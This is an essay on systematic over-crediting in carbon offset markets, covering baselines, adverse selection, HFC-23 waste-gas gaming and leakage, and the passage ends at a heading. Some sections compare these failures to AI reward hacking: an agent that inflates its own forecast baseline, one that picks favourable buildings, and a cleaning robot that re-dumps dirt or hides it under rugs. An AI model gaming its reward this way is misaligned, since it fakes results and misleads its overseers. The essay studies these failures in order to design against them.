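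A cookstove project in Myanmar received the first credits issued under the Paris Agreement. According to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), updated values and more conservative calculations gave the project about 40 percent fewer credits than the CDM's rules would have. This is an improvement, but if the CDM's rules had over-credited the project ninefold, it would still receive more than five credits for every tonne saved. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch estimated in *First wave of Article 6 carbon credits misfire spectacularly* (2025) that only one in 26 credits from the first project in line for the new market would be real. After the UN body tightened the rules, the group concluded in *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) that the first two approved projects still massively overestimated their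 effect.

### Metering and integrity

Metering is not enough to make credits sound. Among metered project types, achievement ratios range from 68 percent for HFC-23 to 16 percent for SF6 and zero for wind power in China.

The two waste gases are the closest comparison. For both, a chemical plant feeds a potent greenhouse gas into a destruction unit and earns credits for the amount destroyed. The ratios differ fourfold because they depend on how much extra gas the plants produced once destroying it became profitable. An accurate flow meter would have recorded the extra gas, which would have increased the payment. The wind farms also delivered real electricity, but researchers found no significant evidence that the farms had needed the credits to be built.

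Six project types are too few for a statistical test, and only three of them are metered. The two waste-gas ratios rest on five projects, three in Russia and two under the CDM. Probst and colleagues could use the two CDM projects, out of 19 HFC-23 projects in the original study, because each had a period when it could not claim credits, which they could compare with periods when it could. Other plants may have behaved better or worse.

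These cases are few, but they are enough to show that metering does not guarantee accurate credits. They cannot show how much metering helps. The cookstove methodologies are better evidence on that question because they measure the same kind of project in different ways, and the more direct measurements were associated with less over-crediting.

Romm and colleagues also cite a study that matched CDM projects proposed by Chinese manufacturers with the firms' emissions data. It concluded that the wrong projects can receive credits even when technical monitoring is "essentially perfect", because regulators cannot see everything that goes into a firm's decision to invest.

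## Additionality and the baseline that nobody can measure

No instrument can measure a project's baseline, because the baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Additionality can't be measured either, because once a wind farm is built, nobody can observe whether its owner would have built it without the credits.

Sometimes a baseline is wrong because the developer chose the wrong data. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) explain in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* that Brazil greatly reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012, but forest projects there based their predictions on the high rates of earlier years. Developers may make such choices innocently, although Probst and colleagues conclude that many of them "pick favourable data". Either way, an auditor who knows the region can find the mistake in the project's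 documents.

Self-selection is harder to catch, because an auditor could check every document from every project and find nothing wrong. The baseline may be calculated honestly and be correct for the average landowner or firm, but the ones who sign up may be far from average.

### Paying forests for being above average

Suppose the forests in a region hold between 60 and 140 tonnes of carbon per hectare, spread evenly over that range. The average is 100. A regulator assumes that owners would otherwise log their forests down to the average, and pays them for every tonne above it. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity each tonne of carbon earns one credit.)

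Owners with less than 100 tonnes per hectare would earn nothing, so they stay out. Those who enrol have between 100 and 140 tonnes per hectare, with an average of 120, so they earn an average of 20 credits per hectare. If none of them had been planning to log, they earn those credits for doing nothing, even though the surveyors measured every tree correctly and the regional average is accurate.

Economists call this adverse selection. It occurs when one side of a deal knows more about its own situation than the other does, and enters mainly when the terms are too generous. Insurers face it when the people who expect to claim buy the most cover.

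The regulator could sort the forests more finely. If it puts those with 60 to 100 tonnes in one group and those with 100 to 140 in another, the group averages are 80 and 120. The upper half of each group enrols, averaging 10 tonnes above the baseline, so the unearned credits fall from 20 per hectare to 10. With *n* groups of equal width they fall to 20/*n*, and they reach zero only if every forest has its own baseline.

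Raising the baseline to 140 tonnes would also help, because nobody would earn credits for trees they already had. But the owner of a 60-tonne forest would have to add 80 tonnes before earning any credits, and would probably not bother.

### California's regional averages

California lets companies under its emissions cap use credits from forests across the United States. Romm and colleagues note that the state designed its offset programme to avoid the faults of the CDM. The regulator set a common standard instead of relying on each developer's account of what would have happened without the project.

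Most of the credits reward "improved forest management", such as waiting longer between harvests. A project receives a large batch of credits at the start, equal to the carbon surveyors measure on the site minus the average carbon in its baseline scenario over the next 100 years. Owners can base this scenario on any legal and financially feasible harvest, but its average carbon may not fall below the regional average for similar forest.

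*Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that the baseline was within 5 percent of that floor in 89 percent of the projects examined. The regulator's regional averages therefore largely determined how many credits an owner received.

Badgley and colleagues transcribed the records of 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million of these initial credits. They recalculated each regional average using government survey plots whose mix of tree species was similar to the project's. By this standard, the state had issued 30.0 million credits too many, or 29.4 percent of the total (90 percent confidence interval 20.1 to 37.8).

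The Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, resemble the invented example. The regulator's average for mixed conifer forest there was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. But the region combines a wet western area, where such forests average 150.5 tonnes, with two drier areas, where they average 120.6 and 100.6. An average forest in the wet area could claim credit for 28.7 tonnes per acre as soon as it enrolled, and most of the projects were in the wet area.

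A project in New Mexico also benefited from an odd classification. Its main trees were Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the regional average was zero. It received 4.4 million initial credits. It would have received none if it had been compared with forests of its own species, because it had less carbon than their average.

These calculations are unusually solid because they do not require a guess about what any owner would have done. But they leave out a large part of the problem, since an owner whose forest exceeds even the corrected average may never have planned to log. California meant the initial credits to attract owners of carbon-rich forests, so the clustering of projects does not prove that developers looked for flaws in the averages. Badgley and colleagues also found a few projects that had received too few credits.

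In Legal Planet's *The Not-So-Good News About Carbon Offsets*, an interviewee named Gray expresses confidence in the programme's rigour, citing several rounds of amendments and favourable court rulings. The amendments raised the New Mexico average from zero to 8.74 tonnes per acre, but according to Badgley and colleagues, the basic crediting method had not changed since the programme began.

### Indian wind farms that did not need the money

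The CDM judged each project separately. For renewable energy, a developer calculated the project's expected annual rate of return with and without revenue from credits. The project counted as additional if it reached a benchmark return only with that revenue. If the benchmark is 12 percent, a wind farm that would return 10 percent without credits and 13 percent with them passes. One that would return 12.5 percent without credits should fail, but its developer supplies the forecasts and has an incentive to underestimate that return.

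Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the result without relying on those forecasts or making their own. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which the CDM had registered. They then looked for registered farms that had greater capacity, a windier site and a shorter distance to the grid than an unsubsidised farm in the same state and year. If a developer had built the worse farm without help, the better one presumably did not need help either.

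For example, a registered farm of 91.8 megawatts opened at Jangi, in Gujarat, in 2011. An unsubsidised farm of 7.5 megawatts opened ten miles away the same year. The smaller farm's site was expected to produce about 5 percent less power per megawatt and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

The researchers found 257 registered farms like the one at Jangi. These accounted for 52 percent of the credits that the CDM had approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because a farm could be profitable without having an obviously worse neighbour. If polluters used all the credits to justify their own emissions, the result was an extra 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

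The small farms may have had advantages that the data did not show, such as cheap land. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer. They concluded that a hidden advantage would have to track the CDM's decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result. The other registered farms may also have saved more carbon than their credits claimed, but to make up the difference they would have had to save 2.12 tonnes per credit.

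A lottery would have sent fewer credits to these obviously profitable farms than the CDM did. Calel and colleagues attribute this to regulators as well as developers. The Indian authorities, who screened projects first, wanted to promote development and often favoured large farms in good locations. The CDM's Executive Board had limited means to check or reject the applications that host countries forwarded.

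### Chinese factories that were about to grow

The Board had better information about factories, but it still approved many projects that did not need credits. *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits under the CDM, typically for recovering waste heat, switching fuels or making a process more efficient. The study matched these firms to others that had similar emissions beforehand but never applied.

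*Paying to Pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) reports that firms with registered projects had predicted their emissions would fall by about 20 percent. Over the four years after the projects started, their emissions instead rose by 49 percent relative to matched firms. Firms that proposed a project but did not get it registered also grew, and their emissions rose by 25 percent. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so the increase came from higher production.

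Chen and colleagues used a model of how firms decide to invest to attribute 35 points of the 49-percentage-point increase in emissions to selection and 14 to growth that the projects caused. For example, a firm might emit 100 tonnes a year and promise to cut this to 80. Four years later it emits 149 tonnes, while similar firms still emit 100. On the model's estimates, it would have reached 135 tonnes without the project because it was already about to expand. The project then made production cheaper, so the firm produced more and emitted another 14 tonnes a year, even though it had claimed the project would save 20.

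The CDM attracted firms that were about to expand because its Board did not try to forecast their growth. Efficient equipment saves more money in a busy factory, so an investment can pay off either because the equipment is cheap or because the firm will soon produce more. The Board could look at the equipment's cost, and it tended to reject projects with high stated returns. If its equipment was expensive, a firm about to expand could therefore look as if it needed credits when it didn't.

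A 2024 draft by Chen and colleagues shows how adverse selection persists despite near-perfect technical monitoring. In its model, the Board knows exactly a firm's initial emissions and how much more efficient the project will make it. The Board's estimate of the firm's investment cost has a correlation of 0.75 with the true cost. Even so, 36 percent of the registered firms would have invested without credits, and the Board rejects almost 40 percent of the applicants that do need them.

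In the model, about 30 percent of the credits go to firms that would have invested anyway, however strictly the Board screens. This is because a stricter test discourages firms that need the credits in roughly the same proportion as firms that don't.

The total increase is better established than its causes, because the researchers calculated emissions from firms' fuel records but had to infer the causes from a model. The 2024 draft attributed 40 points to selection and 9 to growth. The emissions data end in 2010, and the researchers could match only about half of the relevant projects to those data.

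### Contrary evidence from Indian manufacturers

Liu and Martin (2016), in *I'm Sitting This One Out*, found less adverse selection in India. Most of the projects they studied had baselines based on one to three years of a firm's past emissions or emissions per unit of output. A firm whose emissions were already falling could therefore earn credits by continuing as before, so such firms should have been especially keen to apply.

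Liu and Martin identified the firms behind more than 600 CDM projects and examined their records from 2001 to 2003, before the programme began. After allowing for size and industry, they found no sign that firms with falling emissions were more likely to apply. The participants later cut emissions per unit of output faster than similar firms, but they also expanded more, which cancelled part of the benefit.

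The rejected applicants' emissions rose, and their emissions per unit of output did not change. If their projects had been profitable without credits, many of these firms should have gone ahead anyway, and their emissions should have fallen. Some of them had probably needed the money from credits, which fits the Chinese estimate that the Board rejected many worthwhile projects.

This is evidence against the idea that every baseline attracts the firms best placed to exploit it. It doesn't refute the Chinese study, which concerns firms that expected to grow rather than firms whose emissions were falling. Liu and Martin also found that applicants were more likely to be expanding their capacity. Their data predate firms' experience of the CDM, and they warn that firms may have learned to manipulate baselines later. They doubt the credits for switching fuels and for blending additives into products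 such as cement, because firms outside the programme did both at similar rates.

### The dispute over deforestation

A developer who protects a tropical forest has to predict how much of it people would otherwise have cleared. West and colleagues checked such predictions at 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas whose past deforestation matched the site's. They then measured deforestation in those areas after the project began.

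Only six sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. Developers of the 18 projects with enough public data had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but comparison with the controls supported only 5.5 million, or about 6 percent. West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: poor forecasts, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation. Their results cannot show how much each contributed.

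In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to an advisory group at Verra, which had certified the projects. But their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

They argue first that the satellite maps were unreliable. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share *f* of intact forest as cleared. If both rates are the same inside and outside the project, then

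apparent difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

In the drier parts of Africa, Mitchard and colleagues put *d* at 0.19 and *f* at 0.08, so a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved only 110. The maps were much better in wet tropical forest, where the same kind of error would hide only 17 percent of the benefit.

Their second objection is to the controls. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna. The project's land was also entirely within a logging concession, while none of the comparison areas contained logging concessions. By stricter tests, 24 of 30 controls failed to match their site's deforestation closely enough before the project began. The results were also unstable, because removing one step from the method reversed the outcome at seven sites.

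Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors. Correcting the errors would raise the published share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, which they concede "is still far from 100%". The poor controls are a more serious problem, because a bad comparison could make a good project look useless.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that developers claimed far too much, but they found more real protection than West and colleagues did. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls on 52 projects in 12 countries and found support for 13.2 percent of the credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times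 as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that four in five of these projects had still protected some forest, and that nine large projects accounted for much of the excess.

These studies also address the critics' main points. For these forests, Swinfield and colleagues found that the gap did not depend on which map they used, and they traced it in large part to developers' biased choices of comparison areas and models.

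A critic could still say that the projects faced some local threat that no data set recorded, so even well-matched controls understate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested how sensitive the results were to hidden factors like this, which they judged unlikely to explain all of the over-crediting. However, these studies share authors. West is one of Swinfield's co-authors, and Swinfield and Guizar-Coutiño worked on both of the 2026 papers.

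### Baselines that developers do not choose

Registries and researchers have proposed that someone other than the developer set the baseline. A government or registry can set one for a whole province or country, or an evaluator can update it each year using control plots that resemble the project.

An official baseline prevents developers from choosing convenient data, but they can still choose which forests to enrol. California's regulator set the regional averages itself, and owners of forests that naturally held more carbon than average still received credits for the difference. A province's official baseline would have to reflect the risk to each patch of forest, or developers could enrol remote valleys that nobody was going to clear.

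Control plots account better for changes outside the project. If the price of beef falls and ranchers stop clearing land everywhere, deforestation falls in the control plots too, so the project earns no credits for the decline. West and colleagues favour this approach but warn that good matches may not exist, or that people may clear them during a long project. Somebody could also damage the control plots on purpose to make the project look better.

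Even untouched, well-matched control plots don't show what a particular owner was planning. Suppose half the owners of forests that look identical from space intend to clear 10 percent of their land, and the other half intend to clear none. The control plots will then lose 5 percent on average. An owner who never meant to clear anything gives up no income by enrolling and earns credits for saving 5 percent. An owner who did mean to clear must give up the income from 10 percent of the land for the same credits, so the offer is most attractive to owners who would have kept their forest anyway.

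Swinfield and colleagues conclude that independent assessors and stricter methods are "critical but insufficient", and that evaluators must also check each project afterwards against a credible comparison. Little evidence exists yet on how the new rules perform. The University of Cambridge reports that registries have largely phased out the first generation of methods but have not fully introduced the next.

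Evaluations of old projects are a partial test because they show how many credits the projects would have received with matched controls. Swinfield estimates that they would have received about a tenth as many as they did. But the researchers chose those controls after the fact, when no developer could profit from interfering with them. Control plots might become less reliable if they determined next year's payments.

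### Forecasts that an AI system can influence

An AI system that earns reward for beating a forecast may be able to change the forecast. Suppose an agent runs the heating in an office building and earns reward for using less energy than a forecast based on the previous month. The building needs 100 megawatt-hours a month. If the agent wastes 20 in the first month, the forecast for the second is 120. The agent then earns a reward of 20 by using the normal 100, even though the energy meter is correct in both months.

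Letting the agent choose its tasks creates the forest problem instead. Say it can pick 100 buildings out of 1,000, and its designers compare each one with the average for buildings of the same size. The agent could earn reward without saving anything by picking buildings with new boilers or departing tenants. It doesn't need to understand that this is cheating, because training strengthens whatever choices led to reward. An agent that reads maintenance records and tenants' emails may know much more about each building than its designers do, just as the Chinese firms knew more about their own growth than the Board did.

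Designers have one option that the CDM's Board lacked. Instead of letting the agent choose its buildings, they could assign it 100 at random and use the other 900 as a measured comparison. That would remove the selection, provided the agent could not affect the other 900. If it could turn up the heating in those buildings, it could earn reward by wasting energy there, much as a developer could earn credits by damaging a control forest.

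## Producing a pollutant in order to be paid for destroying it

A company that earns credits for destroying a waste gas can earn more by making more of the gas, even if its meters are accurate. Chemical plants that made a common refrigerant could do this under both Kyoto crediting systems, and several of them appear to have done so, based on their own monitoring reports.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

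HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick coatings. Manufacturers make it by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, so that fluorine replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in each molecule. In a few molecules it replaces all three, which produces HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas with few uses. A plant typically makes 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Engineers can lower this rate, though not to zero, by adjusting the process, and they normally have a reason to because the by-product uses up fluorine. Plants usually vent the gas unless somebody pays or forces them to destroy it.

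The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*. Without any limits, a plant that destroys all its HFC-23 earns

credits = tonnes of HCFC-22 × waste rate × 11,700

A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. At a waste rate of 3 percent, it destroys 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 3.51 million credits. If its engineers cut the waste rate to 1.5 percent, it earns 1.755 million credits. The plant releases almost no HFC-23 either way, but at $10 a credit, the cleaner process reduces its revenue by $17.55 million a year. The higher waste rate harms the atmosphere when buyers use the extra 1.755 million credits to justify their own emissions.

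Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the crediting rules, put the operating cost of destroying the gas at about 8 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. China taxed the revenue from these credits at 65 percent, but a plant still kept $3.50 from a $10 credit, more than forty times the operating cost. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024), a campaign group's history of the gas, reports that in the 2012 financial year India's largest HCFC-22 producer earned about $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant.

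In 2004 the chemical company DuPont warned the CDM's rule-writers that a default waste rate of 4 percent was too high and would discourage plants from producing less HFC-23. DuPont's own American plant had a waste rate of 1.37 percent.

### What plants did when they could not earn credits

The CDM soon limited the credits a plant could claim. Under the rules for most projects, a plant could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate credits could not exceed 3 percent or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower.

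The production cap made it possible to see how plants ran without the incentive, because a plant that reached its cap early could earn no more credits that year, whatever its waste rate. In its request, Carbon Market Watch examined the reports of 17 plants and found two, one in Mexico and one in China, that spent a whole monitoring period in this position. Both had much lower waste rates in these periods than when they could claim credits.

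According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*, the Chinese plant averaged an HFC-23 rate of 1.1 percent over five months while making a normal amount of refrigerant. Its lowest annual rate before crediting was 1.64 percent, and it ran above its capped rate when it could earn credits. If it could have kept to 1.1 percent all year, about a third of the credits it earned at a capped rate of 1.64 percent were for gas it didn't need to make.

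Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, reached the same conclusion about the programme's incentives in a 2011 article. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) called the evidence "compelling".

The other 15 plants provide weaker evidence because they had no such period. Eleven ran at or just above their capped rate in report after report, although most plants' rates had varied much more before crediting began. One started below its cap and then rose above it in every later report. The remaining three were sometimes above the cap and sometimes below it, so their managers either had not noticed the incentive or chose not to act on it.

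Plants also timed their production to fit the crediting rules. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut output or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap.

The panel, which advised the CDM's Executive Board, confirmed the allegations for the specific plants but said this was "not universal behavior". It noted that a plant might sensibly schedule its annual maintenance after reaching the cap. It also found that the rules did not stop an operator from measuring the HFC-23 concentration several times and reporting the most attractive result. Some of the clustering may therefore reflect selective reporting rather than actual changes in HFC-23 concentration.

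### Gas that plants destroyed without credit

The caps also meant that plants destroyed some HFC-23 without receiving credit for it. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that this roughly cancelled the over-crediting. In their central estimate for 12 plants, the plants received credit for destroying 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the CDM, and no credit for destroying 5,941 tonnes that they would have emitted.

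The near-perfect match depends on the growth rate assumed in the central estimate, which one expert on the gas suggested. In a scenario where plants would gradually have installed incinerators without the CDM, over-crediting exceeds the uncredited destruction by 7,977 tonnes. If emissions would instead have kept rising quickly, the uncredited destruction exceeds over-crediting by 34,000 tonnes.

Munnings and colleagues also project each plant's emissions forward from their 2002 level, so they do not allow for a plant that could have lowered its waste rate, as the Chinese one did. They may still be right that the programme did little net harm, but an individual plant still earned more by producing more waste until it reached its caps.

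### Russian plants after the caps came off

In Russia, two industrial sites were not held to the caps. They made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Kyoto accounting counted one tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some SF6 escapes during production, and the operators earned Joint Implementation credits for destroying this waste as well as HFC-23. Their three projects received 54 million credits.

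Two of the projects initially applied the CDM's caps. In June 2011 they removed the caps from their calculations, retroactive to January 2010. According to *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, production of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011. The third project never had a cap, and when it won approval in 2011–12 it claimed credits going back to 2008.

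| Waste as a share of useful output | Before crediting | After |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23, at the plant with the larger rise | About 1% | More than 4% |
| SF6, at the Perm plant | 2% | 16.9% |

The HFC-23 figures come from the Environmental Investigation Agency and the SF6 figures from Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Most of the extra gas came from higher waste rates rather than from making more product, so rising demand cannot explain most of the increase. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of the credits for the periods without caps.

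The auditors did not prevent plants from producing HFC-23 in order to be paid for destroying it. One auditing firm confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the sites had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the projects started. A second firm confirmed revised documents stating that the sites had destroyed none before then. It also approved reports in which a plant burned more HFC-23 than it had generated.

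The SF6 projects claimed to destroy between 93 and 199 tonnes a year, but Russia's national inventory listed no more than 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions in any year from 2000 to 2007. Either the plants made much more waste than before, or some of the numbers were wrong and not all the extra gas existed. The researchers concluded that the operators had increased their waste, which fits the timing.

The researchers did not claim to have proved fraud. In the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, Schneider says only that a company would be "damaging the climate for profit" if it produced more gas just to destroy it. In Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*, Vladyslav Zhezherin, another co-author of the Joint Implementation study, suspected corruption in the approval of Russian and Ukrainian projects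 but said "We don't know for sure". The two Russian companies did not respond to the journal Nature's request for comment.

### Caps, a lower rate and a ban

The production cap removed the reward for raising output above past levels, and a related rule excluded newly built plants. The cap on the waste rate removed the reward for generating waste at more than a plant's lowest historical rate. The best evidence that these limits worked comes from Russia, where waste jumped when the limits were removed.

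But the caps gave a plant no reason to improve on its past rate, and a plant with falling sales could still profit by producing up to its cap. The caps were also based on a period that companies might have anticipated. News of the programme came out in 2003, and 14 of the 19 CDM plants had their highest output in 2004, the last year that counted towards the caps. The UN panel considered this inconclusive because demand for HCFC-22 was growing anyway.

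In November 2011 the CDM cut the maximum waste rate from 3 percent to 1 percent. Plants can rarely get below 1 percent without an incinerator, so under the new rule almost none could gain by making more HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. They could still gain by making more HCFC-22. The hypothetical plant would earn 1.17 million credits at the new rate, worth $11.7 million at $10 each.

For this reason Carbon Market Watch had asked for a rate of 0.2 percent, which would leave the plant with 234,000 credits. It calculated that an existing incinerator would still pay for itself at that rate if credits sold for only $1. CDM Watch (2011), as the group was then called, argued that a low rate and a production cap together would keep plants from staying open just for the credits while countries phased out HCFC-22.

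There is little evidence on how well the 1 percent rate worked. It did not apply to crediting periods already under way, and according to a press release on PR Newswire, the Board renewed a South Korean project under the old rules at the same meeting. By then the plants were also about to lose the main buyers of their credits.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits from January 2013, except that they could use them until the end of April for 2012 emissions. One of its reasons was that exceptionally high returns encouraged plants to keep producing HCFC-22 at the maximum level the rules allowed. New Zealand and other markets also banned the credits, and the price collapsed.

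A ban on buying HFC-23 credits removes the incentive to make extra gas, but also the payment for destroying the gas a plant makes anyway. Many of the companies threatened to switch off their incinerators and vent the gas, and global HFC-23 emissions later reached a record high.

Calel had described the bargaining problem behind such threats. To illustrate, suppose a factory would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 5 tonnes with one, while the owner's next best business would emit 1 tonne. The factory is worth running only with credits, and the regulator would prefer that it never opened. But once it is running, refusing the credits means 100 tonnes of emissions and granting them means 5, so the regulator grants them. The owner can predict this and so opens the factory.

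The regulator in this example knows the true baseline, so better measurement would not help. Playing the game repeatedly would not help either, because owners do best by always calling the regulator's bluff. The CDM blocked the simplest version of this game by excluding new HCFC-22 plants, but the owner of an old plant could make a similar calculation about whether to keep it open. Calel recommended that the regulator either find a way to commit to refusing credits or fund the destruction directly.

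Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, has required countries to destroy HFC-23 from these plants as far as practicable. Plants that must destroy the gas at their own expense have no incentive to produce more of it.

### Rewards for cleaning up

An agent can exploit a reward for removing a harm if it can also create the harm, and if the reward per unit exceeds the cost of making and removing it. HFC-23 easily met this condition. At $10 a credit, destroying a tonne earned $117,000 and cost less than $1,000, so making an extra tonne to destroy would have been profitable unless making it cost more than about $116,000.

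A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it vacuums up can exploit its reward in the same way. It can empty its bag onto the floor and vacuum up the same dirt again, and an accurate dirt sensor will count every piece each time. The agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that moved back and forth on one arrow tile exploited a reward with the same structure.

Designers can remove the incentive to cause harm and then undo it by penalizing the harm as much as they reward undoing it. If a cleaning robot loses a point whenever dirt appears and gains one whenever dirt disappears, it gains nothing overall by dumping out its bag and vacuuming up the dirt again. An emissions cap works the same way for a factory with a fixed number of allowances. The factory saves allowances by destroying HFC-23 that it would otherwise emit, but it gains nothing by making another tonne and destroying it.

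This works only if the sensor correctly detects when the harm is gone. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a supply of rugs. The agent cannot create dirt, and would gain nothing by doing so, because its reward follows the change in the number of squares that look clean. However, it can cover dirt with a rug, which makes the sensor register the square as clean. The trained agent covered two patches and took none to the bin.

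Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, along with demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The test used a single fixed layout, and the penalty depended on the program detecting every time the agent used a rug. A regulator who charges a factory for its emissions can't detect gas that bypasses the meter in this way.

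## Leakage and disputes over where to draw the boundary

A project can report an accurate reduction inside its accounting boundary while emissions rise outside it. If a timber company stops logging one valley and logs the next one instead, it has moved its emissions, which is called leakage. Boundary disputes are about who should count emissions. For example, accounting rules can assign the carbon dioxide from a coal plant that supplies a data centre to the power company, the data centre or both, without changing where it is emitted.

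A reported total can fall without any benefit to the atmosphere if emissions shift outside the boundary or into somebody else's account. Better meters inside the boundary would not help, because they don't measure those emissions.

### How logging moves to another forest

Activity leakage occurs when the people a project pays shift their own activity elsewhere. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Adopted revisions to Ecology's US Forest Offset protocol* (2026) gives the example of a landowner who delays harvesting one tract to earn credits and harvests another more heavily to make up for it. Market leakage occurs when other people respond to a change in prices. For example, when a project sells less timber, the price rises slightly, and a logger with no connection to the project cuts a few more trees.

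An auditor can inspect the landowner's other tracts. Market leakage is much harder to find, as Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, explain, because nobody can observe how much of a distant logger's harvest was a response to the higher price. Economists have to estimate it. For a small project, a widely used formula by Brian Murray and colleagues simplifies to

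leakage = *e* ÷ (*e* + *d*) × *s* × *c*

When the price rises by 1 percent, other suppliers increase output by *e* percent and buyers cut purchases by *d* percent. The term *s* runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well other timber can replace the project's. The last term, *c*, is the carbon lost per log in the other forests divided by the carbon lost per log in the project's forest.

With invented values of 1 for *e*, 0.5 for *d*, and 1 for both *s* and *c*, leakage is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 percent. If the other forests lose half as much carbon per log, leakage falls to 33 percent. A very large project would leak proportionately less, because it would raise the price enough to make buyers use less wood.

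### Deductions far below the estimates

Models of reduced timber harvesting in developed countries typically estimate leakage at 70 to 80 percent or more, according to Filewod and McCarney. Romm and colleagues cite a later version of the same paper, which reports that estimates can exceed 100 percent. Leakage above 100 percent means that a project causes more harm elsewhere than it prevents on its own land.

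The number of credits a project earns depends heavily on its leakage rate. A project that keeps 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its trees earns 80 credits at a leakage rate of 20 percent and 20 credits at 80 percent. A developer who deducts 20 percent when the true rate is 80 percent receives four credits for every tonne saved after leakage.

California deducts 20 percent for leakage. In the voluntary market, Filewod and McCarney found that the rules often let developers choose a rate from a range of 10 or 20 percent up to 70, and that projects in a small random sample usually chose one near the bottom. One project in British Columbia deducted about 11 percent from its recent credits, whereas Murray's formula gives 69 percent. That estimate is uncertain, since changing the assumed price responses by 25 percent can move it as low as 58 percent or as high as 78, but even 58 percent is five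 times the deduction. Another developer expected to export 87 percent of its lost output, and it began its calculation by leaving out any leakage those lost exports might cause.

A 2022 study by Atmadja and colleagues looked at projects to prevent forest loss in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru. Romm and colleagues report that developers claimed no leakage for 29 of the 86 projects, deducted a median of 6 percent for 28, and provided no data for the rest. Filewod and McCarney, apparently describing the same study, report that developers claimed no leakage for 26 of 68 projects and made deductions for 28. On either count, developers claimed no leakage for at least a third of the projects.

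Developers have an obvious reason to choose low leakage rates, and auditors have little evidence to challenge them. An accurate estimate requires market data and specialists that a small project can't afford, so registries fall back on rules of thumb.

California's rules also spread the leakage deduction over 100 years, even though most forest projects there receive credit for a large avoided harvest in the first year. In a simplified example, a project that avoids 100 tonnes of emissions at the start would lose only 0.2 credits to leakage in its first year, instead of 20.

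Barbara Haya, who also worked on the cookstove study, examined 36 projects in her 2019 policy brief, *The California Air Resources Board's US Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage*. She concluded that 82 percent of their credits, or about 80 million tons, probably did not represent real reductions. This figure assumes that leakage is deducted immediately and at a rate of 80 percent. If the rate is 40 percent instead, her estimate falls to 51 percent.

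### The difference between timber and carbon

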